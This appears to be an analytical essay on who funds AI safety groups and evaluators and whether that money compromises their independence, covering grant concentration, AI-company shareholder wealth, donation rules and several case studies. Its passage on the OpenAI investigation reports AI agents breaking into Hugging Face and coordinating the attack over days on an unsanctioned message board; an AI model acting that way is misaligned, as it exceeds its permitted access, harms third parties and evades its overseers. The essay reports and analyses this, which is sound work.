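Insurers have a financial reason to assess risks accurately, since they lose money when they underestimate them, but this incentive is weaker for the largest disasters. An insurer with $10 billion in assets loses everything whether a catastrophe costs $20 billion or $2 trillion, so it has little reason to pay for a careful estimate of the difference.

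*Frontier AI Auditing* has some authors who work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain from greater demand for audits. The paper also proposes limits on whom such organisations can hire and how much they can earn from each client, which a group interested only in its own income would be unlikely to suggest. But strict rules can also keep out new competitors, as Stigler argued, and established evaluators may find it easier to get accredited.

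A small trial could provide some of the missing evidence on how payment affects evaluators. For a random selection of new models, a company would hire one evaluator as usual, and a fund would assign and pay another to test the same version with the same access. Some of the models would contain planted faults that neither evaluator knew about. If the company-hired evaluators reported fewer of these faults, across enough models to rule out chance, the difference would measure how many fewer faults are reported when companies choose and pay their own evaluators.

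## Who funds AI safety work: the financial records

The best available evidence of how far AI safety groups depend on their funders comes from grant lists, tax filings and the groups' own disclosures. These records can show which funders would be hard to replace and which donors' money comes from AI companies, but not whether a payment changed anyone's conclusions.

### How much comes from one funder

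Coefficient Giving made about $400 million in public grants for AI safety in 2025. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Longview Philanthropy directed about $60 million, and every other grantmaker gave less.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
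| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 63 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. By the concentration measure described earlier, the field had the equivalent of 1.8 equally sized funders in 2025 and would have 2.7 in 2026.

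Many of these figures are best guesses from public information. The Coefficient total leaves out any grants Coefficient has not published. The Longview forecast assumes Longview will keep giving at the pace of the first half of 2026, when its reported total rose from $89 million to $266 million. The OpenAI Foundation forecast is a guess based on the $130 million in grants the foundation had already announced and its plan to give $1 billion across all causes.

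Some money also appears twice. For example, Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which now makes grants of its own. If a quarter of the other funders' $154 million in 2025 had come from Coefficient, its true share would have been 78%.

The forecast for 2026 is even less certain. According to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected the organisation to give $2 billion to all causes that year, about half of it to global health charities. The other half would have to cover everything else Coefficient supports, including animal welfare, so AI safety could hardly receive a full $1 billion unless the two figures count grants differently. If AI safety received $600 million, Coefficient's share of the 2026 total would be 43%.

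*Who Funds the Watchdogs* also gives a lower share, 30% to 40% of all tracked AI safety funding, and puts Coefficient's grants since 2017 at about $336 million. But Coefficient's public grants for 2025 alone exceeded that amount, so this count is probably out of date or uses a narrower definition. The totals in the table cover only grantmakers, so they leave out what AI companies pay their own safety researchers and what governments spend on AI institutes.

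### Who pays for the tests that companies cite

AI companies usually release a major model with a system card, which describes the model and its tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and to that organisation's funders.

The system cards cited 519 evaluations, and the companies had done 68% of them internally. That leaves about 166, or roughly two per card. The same few outside evaluators appeared in different companies' cards, and some received money from companies whose models they helped evaluate. Brundage and colleagues describe a similarly small field of specialised private groups, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies.

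The outside evaluators' money came largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Some evaluators would share a funder by chance. If each of ten evaluators drew one funder at random from a list of ten, three or four funders would probably have no grantee and others would have several. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found significantly more concentration than this, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A few funders may simply care more about this work than the rest do.

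The mapping relies on what evaluators and funders disclose, so an evaluator with an undisclosed corporate donor would look more independent than it is. Counting evaluations also gives a short automated test the same weight as a month-long investigation. Even so, the argument about outside evaluators' donors concerns only a minority of the evaluations in system cards, because employees of the company that made the model ran 68% of them.

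*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that outside evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, which exposes it to "industry and ideological capture". It also warns that if evaluations normally happen on the companies' terms, people will come to see outside testing as a service to developers rather than to the public. Neither argument is evidence that capture has occurred.

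### The accounts of two grantees

A funder can dominate a field without dominating every group in it, so individual grantees' finances matter too. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI progress and tests models, publishes unusually detailed funding records. Its *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The stated amounts total about $50 million since 2022, of which Coefficient Giving supplied $47.8 million, or 96%. One grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 makes up almost half of the total.

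This calculation leaves out a grant of unstated size from Schmidt Sciences, all the smaller gifts, and the fees Epoch AI charges its clients. Coefficient's share of Epoch AI's total income is therefore below 96%, but probably still very high. The Center for AI Safety received nearly half of its operating revenue between 2022 and 2023 from Coefficient's predecessor, Open Philanthropy, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*.

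An AI safety organisation's income can vary widely from year to year. Redwood Research works on AI control, which covers methods meant to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if the model tries to get around them. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, citing Redwood's tax filings, reports revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024.

Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and kept paying its researchers, even though the second number looks like a collapse. Its assets had fallen from $12 million to $6.5 million in two years, but the remaining $6.5 million could cover more than two years of spending at that rate. Accounting rules may explain much of the swing. An American charity usually records an unconditional grant as revenue when the donor promises it, even if the money has to last for several years. The filing does not name the donors, so it does not reveal whether one of them had decided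 to stop giving or a grant had ended.

In November 2025, Coefficient awarded Redwood $36,566,000, more than 12 times what Redwood had spent in 2024. Revenue in a given year is therefore a poor guide to how secure such a group's funding is. If Redwood hires enough people to spend the money, it will need another very large grant when this one runs out, and few funders could provide it.

### Money from AI companies' shareholders

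Until now, the largest source of AI safety grants has been a fortune made at Facebook. Much of the future funding may come from people who own shares in the companies that evaluators test. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. The pledges were worth about $37.8 billion in total in early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion and each founder held an estimated 1.8% of it.

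Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The company was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of that day (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). At that valuation, the founders' pledges would be worth about $131 billion if each founder still held 1.8% of the company. The real figure is probably lower, because issuing new shares reduces the founders' percentage.

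Employees also have money to give, though most of it is still in shares. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day. Anthropic matches some of their donations with its own stock, and *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* (Weinberg) describes what this costs the company. A charity that accepts a matched gift therefore receives support from both the employee and Anthropic.

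The OpenAI Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026 on areas including disease and the economic effects of AI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team responsible for the foundation's AI safety grants.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. If they gave away 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion annually, close to the $40 billion that Berger now expects. AI safety would receive only part of this, but 5% would be $1.85 billion, slightly more than all the grants expected for AI safety in 2026.

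There are good reasons to doubt that so much money will arrive soon. The estimate assumed that both Anthropic and OpenAI would list their shares, and it is very sensitive to their valuations. The Next Web notes that in Ransohoff's model the annual sum could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Presumably it could also fall a long way if valuations dropped. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first, partly because they are busy, although he thought Anthropic's founders would eventually keep their promises.

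More donors may not mean many more people deciding where the money goes. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor expects Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new wealth. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that in 2025 Coefficient had directed more than $200 million from donors other than her and Moskovitz.

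The new money could also reduce the number of evaluators that a sceptical outsider would call independent. In February 2026 Anthropic recommended that AI companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and required those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led work on this policy, pointed out that his colleagues "could be a major source of donations" to the kind of nonprofits that might do these reviews.

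Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, expects Anthropic's donors to favour groups that run evaluations, do technical research or design workable rules. It expects little money to go to groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. If this happens, donors will be selecting groups rather than influencing them. A donor might also avoid PauseAI for reasons unrelated to Anthropic shares, such as believing that a pause would fail.

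### What happens if the shares fall

Suppose a group gets 80% of its budget from a foundation that keeps 60% of its assets in one AI company. The company's shares lose half their value, so the foundation loses 30% of its assets. If it cuts every grant in proportion, the share of the group's budget that disappears is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24

or 24%. If the group's other donors are all employees of the same company, and they halve their gifts, it loses another 10% of its budget and is down by about a third.

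Foundations do not always change their giving in proportion to their assets. The tax filings in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* show that in the year to June 2022 the foundation's assets fell by 9% while its charitable payments doubled, from $168 million to $344 million. Two years later its assets grew by 35%, to $7.9 billion, but its payments grew by only 12%, to $377 million. Good Ventures was still building up its giving in this period and was paying out about 5% of its assets a year, so it could easily set its payments without following the markets. A foundation that plans to spend everything within ten years would have less freedom to do this.

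The Next Web argues that if AI shares fell, the budget for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger. The budget would probably shrink if donors hold mostly AI shares, but whether the case grew stronger would depend on why the shares fell. The public would need more testing if the cause was a serious accident, but might need less if investors had concluded that AI would improve more slowly than they had hoped.

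Epoch AI invests part of its own funds in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects the gains to come in the situations where its work matters most. This is a reasonable bet on the future of AI, but it gives Epoch AI little protection against a fall in donations, since a sharp drop in AI shares could shrink its savings and its donors' wealth in the same year.

Shareholding also gives a funder a reason to dislike bad news about the company. If the foundation in the example has $10 billion, its stake in the AI company is worth $6 billion. A test report that lowered the share price by 1% would cost the foundation $60 million, about 20 times what Redwood spent in 2024. A donor who has promised the shares to charity would have less to give to causes they care about, though they would not become personally poorer. Most safety reports probably have no visible effect on a share price, so the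 conflict would matter most for the rare report that did.

### Rules about whose money to accept

METR, an evaluator whose reports are among the most widely cited, has become stricter about accepting money from people at AI companies. In an undated fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of these companies. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding, but Barnes conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and the people it worked with on major decisions about risk, and that it had usually been stricter than this in practice. It now states that it cannot accept donations made "by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies.

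This rule costs METR potential donations, because people who work at AI companies are among the most likely to value its work and to be able to pay for it. METR still uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it assesses, in the form of tokens, the units in which companies charge for the use of a model. It also receives money through pooled funds such as Longview's, so an Anthropic employee who gave to one of those funds without naming a recipient could help to pay for METR without breaking its rule.

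The rule also doesn't mention investors. METR has accepted grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from Tallinn, and Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. METR has many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, so losing Tallinn's support would probably harm it less than losing Coefficient's would harm Epoch AI.

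Epoch AI sells work to the companies it studies. Its clients have included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. When it chooses clients, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything it publishes. It promises to disclose sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to its data. It also tries to charge at least as much as commercial consultants, so that charitable donors do not subsidise a company's research.

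Transformer found no published conflict-of-interest policy from the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on gifts from AI company employees. These groups may refuse such gifts, but an outsider cannot tell whether they would. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses donations from the leading AI companies and their employees.

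| Group | Published rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| METR | No money from AI companies or from their employees | Free computing, investors, and gifts that arrive through pooled funds |
| Epoch AI | Paid work for AI companies, with editorial independence and disclosure | Donations from the companies' employees |
| Tarbell Center | No money from leading AI companies or their employees | Foundations whose wealth comes from AI shares |
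| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | None on employees' gifts, as of March 2026 | Any gift from an AI company's staff |

It is unclear which rule better protects honesty. METR's rule removes a payer who might want a milder report. Epoch AI's rule keeps that payer and relies on disclosure, which has sometimes made advisers exaggerate more in laboratory experiments. But selling services gives Epoch AI some income that does not depend on Coefficient, and a group with one dominant donor may need that more than another promise of good behaviour.

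### The dispute over evaluators' independence

In November 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, published an open letter about "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company. The forum asked companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the forum's own members did not fit that description.

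Bak-Coleman mapped the links between AI companies, charities and evaluators. Billionaires invest in the companies and give to the charities, the charities finance the evaluators, and staff move between all of them. Page Hedley, for example, runs a member organisation called Guidelight and previously worked at OpenAI, at a Georgetown University research centre that received grants from effective altruist donors, and at Longview. Bak-Coleman allows that some members are exceptions.

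Bak-Coleman's argument is about public trust and uses the standard in METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under that policy, staff are to imagine publishing the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider would then trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react to the same arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. On this view, the arrangement cannot be defended by saying that the individuals are honest or have sold their shares, because the public cannot check anyone's motives and has to judge by the structure.

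Crozier (2026) had made a related charge in the Washington Examiner two months earlier, reporting in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* that allies of Anthropic were backing organisations that warn about the possible harms of AI. Ties to a company could in principle distort a group's work, either by making it lenient towards that company's models or by leading it to stress dangers that the company also likes to talk about.

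METR's main defence is its record of refusing money. It told Transformer that it had declined donations "in order to maintain our actual and perceived impartiality", and it promises to disclose any conflict of interest it cannot remove. Bak-Coleman's account of charities that finance evaluators fits METR less well than some other evaluators. METR does not name Coefficient among its donors, although METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022.

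Berger defended Coefficient in an interview with Semafor before Bak-Coleman's essay appeared. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said. He argued that philanthropy suits AI safety work because governments move slowly and "you don't necessarily want [the companies] regulating themselves". He added that government institutes in the United States and Britain had struggled to keep their staff.

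His example could have been July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to investigate, and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI with two METR researchers. They could start quickly because donors had already paid for organisations with the right skills. This is a good argument that donor-funded evaluators are better than none, but it does not answer Bak-Coleman's complaint that the public has no reason to regard them as independent.

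The closest personal tie is through Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but argues that nothing in place would prevent it. The lack of evidence is some reason to doubt that it has, since Coefficient publishes many of its grants and its critics have looked, but it is a weaker reason for grants that Coefficient considered and declined, which leave little public trace.

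SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, is a mixed case. Its main funder is Tallinn, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board, and it publishes no conflict-of-interest policy. It consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. An outsider can't tell from this whether SaferAI is being fair or whether a group without those ties would have lowered the score further.

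Banning certain donations would not settle such doubts, because money is not the only possible source of bias. Staff at many evaluators share a worldview with people at Anthropic, and some have worked or trained with them. This may be cultural capture or simply selection, since people who fear advanced AI are the most likely both to found evaluators and to take jobs at a company that advertises its concern for safety. Such people could be stricter testers than average. Researchers could test whether these ties affect judgement by giving evaluators with and without them the same models from several companies, with the companies' names removed, and comparing the results. This might fail if testers recognised a model from its writing style.

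### The case for several large funders

Coefficient Giving thinks it supplies too much of the money for AI safety work. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it admits that other funders could correct its blind spots. It says, for example, that it was slow to accept that progress in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had been paying for some of that research in the meantime. It also names work that Good Ventures is badly placed to support, such as some conservative groups' work on AI policy.

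Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. A group that limits Good Ventures to half of its budget can accept one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. If the limit were a third, it could accept only 50 cents more. Epoch AI would have needed about $46 million more from other donors to bring Coefficient's share of its listed donations down to half.

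Coefficient Giving estimates that it can offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. Coefficient has an interest in this claim because it invites donors who can give at least $250,000 a year to take its advice. Donors who follow that advice would add little independent judgement, though Coefficient also directs people to independent advisers, including Longview.

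A second large funder would make AI safety groups less vulnerable to losing the first, as well as offering a second opinion. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, its charitable fund collapsed too, and AI safety lost about $32 million a year in grants. FTX supplied a much smaller share of the field's money than Coefficient does now. With two funders of equal size, with different assets and staff, most groups would have another place to apply if one failed or changed its mind. The funders could also specialise, since a team that decides on $100 million grants is rarely the best judge of a $50,000 request from someone with an untested idea.

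Some objections to creating a new foundation are practical. Experienced grantmakers are scarce, so it would probably hire them from existing foundations and might reproduce those foundations' opinions at greater expense. Two funders may also pay for the same project without knowing it.

A further objection is that a harmful project needs only one willing funder, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose each funder has a 60% chance of recognising a good project and a 10% chance of mistaking a harmful one for a good one. With a single funder, 60% of the good projects and 10% of the harmful ones get money. With five funders who judge independently, 99% of the good projects and 41% of the harmful ones do.

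How bad this trade is depends on the projects. For a new set of test questions, the worst outcome is usually wasted money, and five funders are plainly better than one. For research that might make dangerous models easier to build, 41% would be alarming. Funders can lower that figure by telling each other why they rejected an application, but the others may then decide against the group before they have assessed its work themselves.

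## How AI safety organisations and funders have acted under pressure

Grant lists show which funders could put pressure on an AI safety organisation, but not how the organisation would respond. Most of the time a group and its funder want the same thing, so the group has no pressure to resist. The more informative cases are those in which somebody risked losing money, access or political support by holding to a position. Several have arisen since 2022, though the behaviour in most of them also has an innocent explanation.

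### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the signatories as people who rarely agree about AI, from safety researchers to those who want it built as fast as possible. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories six days after it was published, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

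The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), says CAIS joined a coalition, but its newsletter says CAIS led the effort.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took some financial risk when it attacked a company just before the company's stock market debut, because a recent donor, Jaan Tallinn, had invested in it. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CAIS $1.1 million and its political arm another $1.6 million, all of it Tallinn's money. But Tallinn may not have minded the attack, since he had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

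In March 2026, Transformer wrote that PauseAI, MIRI and the newer group Evitable were unlikely to receive much money from sales of Anthropic stock. Leaders of all three signed the statement. Other groups might have had more to lose. The roughly 90 names shown early on the website included nobody listed as working for METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or Epoch AI. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, reportedly said that other organisations agreed in private but feared for their relationships or funding.

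The groups with least to lose spoke most freely, as resource dependence theory predicts. However, PauseAI and MIRI were unlikely to receive Anthropic money because they already opposed what Anthropic does, so the same pattern would appear even if money had never silenced anyone. Evaluators also have a professional reason not to sign, since a tester who publicly calls a company unsafe will find it harder to persuade anyone that the next test of that company's models was fair.

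Hendrycks's remark is second-hand evidence, and it covers two different fears. A director who stays silent to protect a grant might speak after finding another donor, but one who stays silent because of friends at Anthropic would not. The second case is closer to cultural capture. Some people may also have had legal reasons for staying silent. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post critical of Anthropic, describes severance agreements that stopped former employees from disparaging the company. Anthropic retreated from the practice after the public criticised OpenAI for a similar one.

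The critics also have interests. Hendrycks has advised xAI, which competes with Anthropic, and an xAI co-founder signed the statement. But commercial rivalry is a poor explanation for the full list of signatories, which includes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and many professors with no obvious stake in any AI company.

A list experiment, a survey method for embarrassing questions, could test what Hendrycks said. Researchers would show half of the directors of AI safety groups four harmless statements and ask only how many were true of their organisation. The other half would get the same four plus a fifth, "We declined to sign because of a funder." If the averages were 1.5 and 1.8, about 30% of directors would have declined for that reason, and none would have had to admit it. But the field is small, and with 20 directors in each half, chance alone could easily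 produce a gap of that size.

### PauseAI and Coefficient Giving

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said publicly that Coefficient Giving did not fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests," according to Transformer.

The suspicion has some basis. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, and an online discussion, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, lists Coefficient's main donor, Moskovitz, among the company's early investors. Berger's remark about "the Anthropic Foundation" was about how Coefficient looks to outsiders in general, and does not explain what Coefficient thought of PauseAI.

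Coefficient's staff may doubt that a pause would work, or may think that street protests make legislators less willing to listen to other AI safety groups. A general dislike of confrontation is a less convincing reason, because Coefficient's animal welfare programme has funded groups such as The Humane League, whose campaigns put public pressure on food companies. Those campaigns usually make a narrow demand, such as an end to buying eggs from caged hens, and the funder can count the companies that meet it. PauseAI asks for something much larger, with no partial victories that are easy to count.

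Coefficient's records of rejected applications could help to settle whether it was protecting Anthropic when it refused to fund PauseAI. If it was, a campaign aimed only at OpenAI should have had a better chance of funding than an equally good campaign aimed at every company. The refusal would look more like an ordinary judgement about the work if several donors with no Anthropic shares had also examined PauseAI's plans and declined. Agreement among donors who all rely on Coefficient's advice would be much weaker evidence.

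### Investigating OpenAI on its own premises

The best evidence that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings is the investigation of OpenAI's agents after they broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt was employed by Redwood but worked under contract to METR.

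OpenAI controlled the conditions of the six-day visit and could remove material from the report before publication. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they pointed out. This assurance is useful, but readers have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

The three investigators also depended on OpenAI's technology. They used an estimated $400,000 of credits for OpenAI's models, according to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*. That is about a seventh of what Redwood spent in 2024. The credits were a weak incentive to favour OpenAI, because the researchers could not save them or use them to pay salaries. But without them, three people could have examined far less of the evidence in six days. The investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's models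 could weaken their work. A model might miss a fault that it shares with the agents under investigation.

Some readers complained that OpenAI had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American aircraft accidents without needing the airline's permission. METR also wants a fuller investigation. According to The Decoder, METR thinks it should cover questions such as whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

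OpenAI's choice of investigators suggests that it wanted more than reassurance, but the incident was a fairly easy test of their independence. Another company had been attacked, so OpenAI could not have kept the matter entirely private, and a critical report by respected outsiders may have harmed it less than silence. The test would be harder if evaluators found a serious fault that nobody else knew about, just before a profitable release.

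If OpenAI later gives METR less access than evaluators who have written milder reports, other groups will learn that criticism can reduce their access. If a court or regulator obtains the complete records, outsiders could compare them with the report and see whether the redactions or the short visit kept anything serious out of it.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

Epoch AI released its FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. The public learned of the payment only around the time OpenAI announced, the next month, that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

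Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it did not say who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

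The contract gave OpenAI control over disclosure, and OpenAI benefited from the delay because the first readers thought FrontierMath had no ties to the companies whose models it would rank. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems also did not know that an AI company was paying, but the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more systematic and transparent with them. Inexperience or a wish to avoid awkward questions would explain that omission better than pressure from OpenAI.

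Besides promising public disclosure, Epoch AI committed to telling future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. In April 2025 it also published a result unfavourable to OpenAI, a score of about 10% for the released version of o3. OpenAI had reported 25% for an earlier version, which used more computing power and was tested on a somewhat different set of problems, so both figures may be right. Still, an evaluator that wanted to please its client could have left the lower score unpublished.

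The 50 reserved problems allow a partial check on whether access to the answers helped OpenAI. If its models did much better on the other 250 problems than on these 50, and other companies' models did not, its training data had probably included the answers. With only 50 problems in the smaller set, a gap of ten percentage points could easily be luck, though a gap of 25 probably would not be. The check also cannot detect subtler advantages, such as using the problems to decide which training methods to pursue.

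### Two funders that withdrew

The collapse of FTX in 2022 is the closest thing AI safety has to a natural experiment on funding, because neither the grantees nor the other donors caused it. Some grantees never received money they had planned to spend, and others gave money back. The Alignment Research Center, where METR began, decided to return a grant of $1.25 million. Effective Ventures, which housed several effective altruist charities, agreed to pay the bankrupt company's estate about $27 million, the full amount it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The estate also investigated $6.5 million that had gone to CAIS.

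Time magazine reported in 2023 that leading effective altruists had received warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, years before FTX collapsed. The accusation of capture is that people who hoped for his money had reason not to look closely. In their defence, professional investors such as Sequoia Capital also missed the fraud, even though they stood to lose money by missing it. This is a good excuse for failing to discover the fraud but a weaker one for disregarding a specific warning. Testing whether money made the difference would require comparing how people with and without FTX grants reacted to the same warnings.

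The other possible effect came after FTX went bankrupt, when its former grantees had to appeal to the remaining donors, above all Open Philanthropy. If funding shapes agendas, the grantees' work should have moved towards Open Philanthropy's preferences. Simply comparing their work before and after the bankruptcy would be misleading, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks later and changed what people in the field wanted to study.

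A better comparison would be between former FTX grantees and groups that already had Open Philanthropy's support. ChatGPT's release affected both. If, for example, 40% of the FTX grantees changed their main subject within two years, compared with 25% of the other groups, the extra 15 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the effect of losing the funder. The estimate would be rough because FTX gave quickly to new, untested groups, which are more likely to change direction anyway.

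Good Ventures, by contrast, withdrew funding in 2024 from several kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had previously recommended to it. These included right-leaning think tanks, outreach to secondary-school pupils, research on whether AI systems might be conscious, and the "rationality" community around LessWrong, a website where much early writing on AI risk appeared. Moskovitz publicly cited risks to reputation and limits on his time and attention.

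By one estimate, organisations in the affected areas could then apply for only about a quarter of the philanthropic money in AI safety. They also had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's next round, even though the fund gave away more than $19 million rather than the planned $5 million to $15 million. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, faced a large shortfall, appealed to the public for donations and stayed open.

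These figures suggest how a donor can steer a field without giving instructions. At the upper end of the range, a project in an excluded area had to look three times as cost-effective as one elsewhere to win the same support. A director with two good ideas, only one of them in a permitted area, would have reason to propose that one. The withdrawal was not in itself capture, though, since Moskovitz and Tuna are entitled to decide what to do with their money, and Open Philanthropy told other donors about the gaps.

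It is not known how many groups changed their work to stay eligible. Researchers could study organisations whose work was close to an excluded area, comparing their grant applications from before and after 2024. If the organisations changed only their vocabulary and kept the same experiments, that would be decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. If they also changed their experiments, while similar groups with other donors did not, the funder's influence would be the better explanation.

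### The renamed government institutes

Government institutes depend on ministers' support rather than on foundations. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI.

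This was not goal succession in the strict sense, because neither institute had achieved its original purpose or failed at it. Neither died by the definitions Kaufman and his critics used, because each kept its parent department and continued to test models.

The simplest explanation for these changes is that both institutes obeyed their elected governments. No statute fixed either institute's purpose, so governments could redirect them as they liked. In the United States, a new president took office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main order on AI. Lewis found that agencies are more likely to close when their political opponents take power, so the American institute might well have disappeared if it had kept its old name and aims. The British change is a little different because the same Labour government had supported the institute under its old name for seven months.

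Two facts suggest that the governments may have been serving the industry. CAISI's new role suited AI companies, which preferred voluntary standards to binding rules, and on the day Kyle announced the British change, his department also announced a partnership with Anthropic on using AI in public services. Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence that companies sought the changes and helped to bring them about. Support for an institute is a poor guide to whom it serves. Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported that the industry and AI safety advocates both backed a bill to give CAISI a basis in law when two senators reintroduced it in February 2026.

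The British institute's work seems to have changed less than its name. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million grant programme, backed by Anthropic among others, for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. CAISI's work fits its new instructions more closely. In September 2025 it published a study of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and found them less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The findings may well be accurate. Equally critical findings about American models would be better evidence of CAISI's impartiality, although American companies often fix faults privately after cooperating with testers.

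Whether self-preservation played a part depends on who proposed the new priorities. If ministers did and officials complied, the institutes behaved as government bodies should in a democracy. It would be closer to goal displacement if the institutes' leaders volunteered to drop unpopular subjects to keep their budgets. Internal correspondence from late 2024 and early 2025 would probably show which happened.

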